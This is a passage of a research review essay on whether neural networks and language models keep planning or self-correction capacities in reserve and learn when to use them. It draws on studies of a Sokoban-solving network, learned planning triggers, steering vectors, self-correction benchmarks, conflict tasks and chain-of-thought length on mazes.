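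The ability to plan partly carries over to larger puzzles. The network's output stage fits only boards of 10 by 10 squares, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with simple probes that work at any size. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 by 10 in both directions, compared with 221 of 486 that were no larger than the training boards. In simple zigzag corridors, it solved boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones however long it ran. In the later work, strengthening the connections that extend paths kept long paths from fading and let the network solve a 40-by-40 level.

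The network plans on familiar kinds of level, not only on unfamiliar ones. Bush and colleagues found plans on levels like those in training, and erasing the plans hurt performance on levels of the usual size. The network does tend to take more time when its plan is poor. This is more like Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain's account of experts, in which higher-level control rarely switches off.

The training may also have done little to encourage a reserve, because solutions to 900,000 levels would be hard to memorize. A better test would repeat a few levels thousands of times among many new ones. If the path grids became inactive on the repeated levels but still filled in on new ones, the network would be holding its planning in reserve.

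### Learning when to plan

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, built an agent that only had to learn when to use a planner. Its reactive policy consists of four neural networks that together choose a move immediately. They learned by imitating the planner on half of the tasks, so the other half were unfamiliar to them. The designers supplied the planner, a standard search program with a perfect model of the world. The experiment can therefore show what an agent learns to treat as a reason to plan, but not whether training would produce or preserve a planner.

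The five tasks included pushing boxes, unlocking a door and moving a robot arm around obstacles. Each move took one unit of time, and planning added half a unit for every step planned. Ten reactive moves took 10 units and ten planned moves took 15, so planning ten moves was worthwhile only if it saved more than five units.

Another network chose between reacting and making a short, medium or long plan. It received the reactive policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, and a short history of this information, but did not see the task directly. In all five tasks, it reached the goal at a lower average cost than always reacting or always making plans of the same length. The researchers then removed one kind of information at a time and retrained the network.

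| Information removed | Average cost, all tasks | Average cost, box pushing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 24.3 |
| Distance to the goal | 25.7 | 20.9 |
| Previous choice | 27.0 | 36.3 |
| Uncertainty | 36.8 | 73.9 |
| History | 43.5 | 110.7 |

The agent therefore relied mainly on the reactive policy's uncertainty and its own recent progress. Both mattered most in box pushing, where some mistakes were irreversible. Removing the uncertainty score made less difference in three of the other tasks, perhaps because the agent could still detect problems from its recent progress.

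Using uncertainty to decide when to plan resembles the rule Daw and colleagues proposed and can fail in a similar way. If all four reactive networks assign high confidence to the same wrong move, their uncertainty is too low to trigger planning. The history can help in such cases because it can show that the agent has stopped getting closer to its goal. In one navigation task, the reactive policy sometimes got stuck on obstacles, and the results suggest that the agent detected this and switched to planning.

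The agent also used its reactive policy more often when planning took more time, sometimes even on unfamiliar tasks where that policy chose poor moves. The expected-value theory of control predicts the same for people.

In a final experiment on three of the tasks, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's moves. Its uncertainty fell, and the agent planned less and less until it only reacted, much as people's skills become automatic with practice. The planner remained intact only because it was a separate program that training could not change. Labiosa and Hanna leave open whether the agent would start planning again if its reactive policy became worse.

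## Experiments on language models

Unlike Labiosa and Hanna's agent, a large language model has no separate planner, but it may have learned useful ways of reasoning from its training text without learning when to use them. Researchers have tested this by triggering that reasoning themselves and measuring how much the model improves.

Most of these experiments involve a chain of thought, the text a language model writes before its final answer. Developers first train a base model to predict text. They can then turn it into a reasoning model by training it to write long chains of thought, in which it tries out, checks and sometimes abandons steps.

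### Borrowing the trigger from another model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model built from it. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Four were trained by distillation, in which a model imitates chains of thought written by a stronger one. The ninth had both kinds of training.

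The researchers combined the two models in each pair as follows:

1. They recorded the reasoning model's internal activity as it wrote, and had an algorithm sort its sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result.
2. For each kind of step, they found a vector, a pattern that makes the base model produce that kind of step when added to its internal activity.
3. They let the base model write solutions to new math problems. Wherever the two models would have continued differently, the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add.

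The base model therefore wrote all the text, and the reasoning model served mainly as a trigger. Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the two models the combination closed:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{combination}-\text{base}}{\text{reasoning}-\text{base}}$$

For example, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved 69.5% of a set of grade-school word problems, and the reasoning model trained from it with reinforcement learning solved 97.2%. The combination solved 95.5%, recovering 94% of the gap between the two models. On harder competition problems, it recovered 60% of the gap for the same pair.

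Recovery averaged about 76% for the reinforcement-trained pairs. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for the distilled pairs, but the four distilled pairs alone average about 8%, and the 11% figure fits their results only if it includes the mixed pair. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it could already produce, while distillation adds new ones. The fairest comparison is at 32 billion parameters, where both kinds of reasoning model started from the same base and ended with similar scores. At that size, recovery on the competition problems was 60% after reinforcement learning and 15% after distillation.

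In two of the reinforcement-trained pairs, picking the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. With random vectors, the base model did worse than it did unaided. The vectors acted on only about 5% to 12% of the text in the reinforcement-trained pairs, too little to determine whole answers.

This is good evidence that a network can have a capacity without the trigger for it. But the reasoning model determined the kind of step as well as the timing, and the researchers had used its text to train the vectors and set their strength. They acknowledge that the low recovery after distillation could also mean that the method failed to find the right vectors. The base model's capacity was also a set of reasoning steps, mostly for mathematics, which is less than a general-purpose search.

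### Correcting the user's mistakes but not its own

A single word can also work as a trigger. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave language models the same mistake in two places. In one condition the user's message contained it, for example by stating that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own reply already began with it, and the model had to continue. A model that corrects the user but not itself can't be failing for lack of knowledge. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

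$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the mistake is the model's}}{\text{accuracy when the mistake is the user's}}$$

Tsui tested 14 models that answer without a chain of thought, on problems ranging from trivial sums to competition mathematics, and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy when the mistake is the model's own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's mistake and 28% after its own has a blind spot of 65%.

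Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. The table compares how often three of the models and their matching reasoning models reached the right answer after their own mistakes.

| Model | No cue | "Wait" added | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.567 | 0.902 | 0.908 |
| Phi-4 | 0.325 | 0.701 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.045 | 0.793 | 0.894 |

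The last row is especially informative because Qwen3-32B is a single network that can answer with or without reasoning first, depending on a setting in the prompt's format. With the same parameters, it recovered from 4.5% of the mistakes in one mode and 89.4% in the other.

These results provide little evidence about whether a model can tell by itself when to reconsider. Every problem contained a mistake, and Tsui put the "Wait" directly after it. The same word after a correct answer might have led the model to abandon that answer.

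The blind spot is also much smaller for mistakes that models actually make. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A better trigger could have fixed at least that share, and perhaps more, since a model may know enough to catch an error and still miss it in the user's message. But for many of the remaining errors, the model probably didn't know the answer.

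Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several standard collections of example answers, the typical example contains no words like "Wait" or "However", while in one collection written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 170. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 examples of such reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76%.

There seems to be more than one way to trigger a correction. Tsui measured how two models' internal activity differed between the user's mistakes and their own. Shifting the activity toward the pattern for the user's mistakes made both models correct themselves more often. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so it must work some other way.

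### Mistakes inserted into a chain of thought

Reasoning models are trained in ways that encourage them to check their work, so they should do better. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted a false step such as 3 + 4 = 6 into a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. On grade-school problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 openly corrected the mistake in less than 6% of cases. In another 55% to 78%, the chain of thought ended with a wrong conclusion, but the model then gave the right final answer. A fourth model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected the mistake in 43% of cases and gave the right answer after a wrong conclusion in another 20%.

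The models might have ignored the chain of thought and solved the problem again. To check this, Phan and colleagues hid the question, leaving the models only the faulty reasoning, and silent corrections still occurred. These corrections are a little like the typists' slower keystrokes after errors that the screen had hidden. They also mean that a reader can't tell from a chain of thought alone whether the model has corrected a mistake.

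Silent correction was rare when no mistake had been inserted. The smallest distilled model reached a wrong conclusion in its chain of thought on 17.5% of the grade-school problems, and gave the right final answer on only about one in nine of those. The other models' rates were lower. One likely reason is that a model's own mistakes tend to occur on problems that are too hard for it, while inserted mistakes are usually in problems it can solve.

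Phan and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity during silent corrections with their activity during ordinary correct answers, and used the average difference as a "critique vector". Adding this vector to Qwen3-4B's activity raised its accuracy on grade-school problems with inserted mistakes from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. The vector therefore affects whether the model recovers from mistakes. On ordinary problems the gains were mostly small, and adding the vector more strongly sometimes led a model to reject correct steps.

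Models cope much worse when more of the reasoning is wrong. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted whole unhelpful passages into models' chains of thought. For example, the chain of thought for a question about polynomials might begin with a discussion of photosynthesis. When asked to judge such passages, most models recognized the irrelevant ones as unhelpful. But when the same passages opened a model's own chain of thought, accuracy fell, in the worst case by 92% of its original level.

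Larger models were better at judging but not always at recovering. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant passage, the smallest model (7 billion parameters) did 1.3 times as well as the largest (70 billion).

Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures and found that in 29 the model had stopped at least once to reconsider some detail of the irrelevant problem, but had never returned to the question. Similarly, the chess players' eyes kept going back to their first idea while they believed they were looking for others.

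An instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Ending the inserted passage with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when the passage contained wrong reasoning or a full solution to a slightly different question, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level. Tsui's "Wait" worked far better, perhaps because Yang and colleagues used longer stretches of bad reasoning and harder questions.

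### Training on artificial mistakes

If models lack a trigger, developers could try to train one by showing them mistakes followed by corrections. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) did this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training examples contained between one and four false steps, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The models learned to produce the sentence and the correction, but not the false step.

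This raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 percentage points compared with training on correct examples alone. It raised accuracy on Sudoku by only about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

The models had learned to recognize artificial mistakes but not natural ones. Wu and colleagues tested them on mistakes made by a version of the same model that had trained only on correct examples. The table shows how often they declared a mistake.

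| Model and task | Artificial mistakes | Natural mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best case, Qwen2.5 on multiplication, the model often failed to correct mistakes it had recognized. It corrected 99% of the artificial mistakes but only 40% of the natural ones, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original mistake.

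The artificial mistakes were realistic. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 false steps for each natural mistake, and for more than 95% of the natural mistakes, at least one false step was identical. But the artificial mistakes appeared at random places, including steps the model could easily do, where it could compare the false step with its own answer. Natural mistakes appear exactly where the model's own answer is wrong. This explanation goes a little beyond what the researchers tested, but it fits their results. The driver has the same problem when her habit produces no conflict.

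This result also casts some doubt on Tsui's more successful training. Tsui used real chains of thought, which may be better examples, but measured the 76% improvement on inserted mistakes, and Wu and colleagues' models would also have looked successful on that kind of test. Reinforcement learning may avoid the problem because the model practices on its own attempts, including its mistakes.

### The Stroop task in text and images

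Researchers can test conflict by giving models and people nearly the same task. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, tested 54 models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared them with published human results. In their Stroop task, a written label replaces the ink color, and the model has to name the labeled color and ignore the color word. The models' accuracy fell from .926 when the word and color matched to .555 when they conflicted, while people's fell only from .976 to .925. When the two conflicted, the models answered with the word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

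Conflict impaired larger models less. It lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, compared with 37 across all the models and 5 in people. Nine models are too few for a firm comparison with people, and the data are compatible with anything from slightly less interference than people show to 14 points more.

People also did the task with colored ink and under time pressure, and no one tested them on the text version. The main limitation for the question of a reserve, though, is that 51 of the 54 models answered at once, without a chain of thought. The results therefore show how well a model's immediate answer withstands conflict, but not whether conflict makes it think harder. One could test that by letting a reasoning model decide how much to write, then checking whether it writes more on incongruent items and whether the extra writing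 makes it more accurate.

*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports how 47 models that can process images performed on a set of conflict tasks, including photographs with misleading labels, such as a tennis racket labeled "skateboard". Average accuracy fell from .852 to .567 when parts of the image conflicted. In harder versions that combined several conflicts, it fell from .634 to .297.

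On the simpler versions of the classic tasks, the largest models did about equally well with and without conflict. On the harder versions, small models did no better than guessing. Larger ones did better than chance on congruent items but worse than chance on incongruent ones, so the misleading information must have influenced them. Wang and colleagues compare this pattern across model sizes to forced-response tasks, where people go from guessing to the wrong habitual response and then to the right one as they are given more time.

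But "computation" here means the number of parameters. A larger model is a different network, often with different training, so comparing it with a smaller one is not like giving the same person more time. The comparison can't show that any one model does more work when it meets a conflict.

### Chain-of-thought length on unfamiliar mazes

Because writing more takes more computation, many people read a long chain of thought as a sign that the problem was hard for the model. Palod, Stechly and colleagues tested this in *Performative Thinking?* (2025) using mazes, whose difficulty they could measure exactly.

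They trained a small transformer, with about 380 million parameters, from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with a record of how A\*, a standard search algorithm, had solved it. A\* first explores the squares that seem to lie on the shortest route, and they measured a maze's difficulty by the number of steps A\* needed. The model learned to write out such a record before giving its route, and it solved 80% of new mazes of the same type.

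On those mazes, harder problems tended to get longer chains of thought. The mazes all came from one algorithm, which produces narrow corridors without loops. When the researchers switched to grids with randomly scattered walls, the link between length and difficulty disappeared. On 100 grids with no walls, where the task is just to walk to the goal, the model found a valid route only five times. On some of the easiest of these grids, it kept writing until it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens.

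Palod and colleagues conclude that how much the model writes depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation the problem needs. The link to distance is less certain than the lack of a link to computation, because they compared only a few types of maze and had no separate measure of distance. If the link to distance is real, the model did in a sense respond to novelty by writing more. But the extra writing rarely helped, so it is a poor example of a reserve.

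The model was also trained only to imitate A\*, which did little to teach it how long to reason. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so a large reasoning model might learn to reason longer when that improves its answers. The same test is hard to run on such a model. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that outsiders can't see the training data of models like DeepSeek-R1, so they can't say for certain which problems are unfamiliar to it. Closed models are even harder to study. Yang and colleagues could not insert passages into the chains of thought of OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the developers gave users no access to them. Results from small or older open models may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

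### Rewarding a model for choosing when to reason

Some developers train the choice directly. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, started with a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to teach it when to answer at once and how long to reason otherwise. Before this training, they had the original model try each problem several times. They then rewarded each new attempt by

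$$r=V\,(1+\lambda\delta)-\alpha,\qquad \lambda=\begin{cases}e^{-\alpha T/\tau} & \text{with a chain of thought}\\ 1 & \text{without one}\end{cases}$$

Here $V$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\delta$ sets the size of a bonus for brevity. The attempt has length $T$, and the original model's average length on that problem is $\tau$. The term $\alpha$ is roughly 0.9 times the original model's success rate, so it is high for easy problems.

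A correct answer after a chain of thought of average length earns about 41% of the bonus if the original model always solved the problem ($\alpha$ = 0.9), and about 91% if it solved the problem one time in ten ($\alpha$ = 0.09). A correct answer without a chain of thought earns the whole bonus in both cases. The bonus therefore favors answering easy problems directly and falls only slightly when the model reasons about hard ones. This is close to the expected-value theory of control, with text length weighed against the expected reward.

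On a set of difficult competition problems, the trained model solved 56% in at least one of three attempts, up from 46%, while writing 28% less. On a set of easier word problems, it improved from 79.4% to 85.7% but wrote 78% more. It still wrote about ten times as much on the difficult set as on the easier one.

This reward depends on difficulty, measured by how often the original model failed, and has no term for unfamiliarity. Unfamiliar problems are often difficult, so a model could still learn to reason about both. But a problem can also be familiar and difficult, like a long multiplication, or unfamiliar and easy, like Palod and colleagues' empty grids. The dangerous case is an unfamiliar problem that looks like a familiar, easy one, because a model that has learned to answer easy problems at once could get it wrong. To find out what a model responds to, researchers would have to vary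 difficulty and familiarity separately and record how much it writes and whether the writing helps.

### A mode switch is not an optimizer

Shim and colleagues' model turns reasoning on or off by itself, while Qwen3 does so according to a setting in the prompt. Both are mode switches, and neither requires a learned optimizer. Training can link long answers to certain kinds of question, just as it can link any other response. The chain of thought that follows may contain a real search or only look like one.

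Valmeekam and colleagues found an example of the second possibility. Like Palod and colleagues, they trained small models on mazes paired with records of A\* searches, but for some models they paired each maze with the record from a different maze. These models did about as well as those trained on the right records, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Models trained on the right records also sometimes wrote an invalid search but still reached a correct route. Reinforcement learning then improved the routes without making the written searches consistently more valid.

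Writing the extra text evidently helped, but not because the text described a search for the route. Large models write in ordinary language and solve many kinds of problem, so the content of their chains of thought may matter more. Venhoff and colleagues' results suggest that it does, since the wrong kind of reasoning step helped much less than the right kind. Still, words like "let me try another way" are weak evidence of what a network computes.

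Something like a search can also happen without any text. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, examined a model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. After each of 30 passes, they read off which of four answers it would give. Asked what starfish are, the model first spread its probability over all four options, then favored "fish", then switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm".

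The model switched answers in this way on 32% of the questions, and it was more accurate on those than on the rest. In 72% of the switches it switched away from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% it switched to the correct one. Its answers kept changing for 54% more passes when the wrong options were plausible than when they had nothing to do with the question.

This resembles a quick habitual response that slower processing then overrides. However, the model only had to choose among four supplied answers, which is far from finding a plan for an arbitrary goal. It also ran all 30 passes on every question, so the slower processing was never held in reserve. The experiment did not vary how familiar the questions were. If the model settled early on questions that appeared often in its training data and kept revising its answers to new ones of equal difficulty, that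 would be closer to what the reserve hypothesis predicts.
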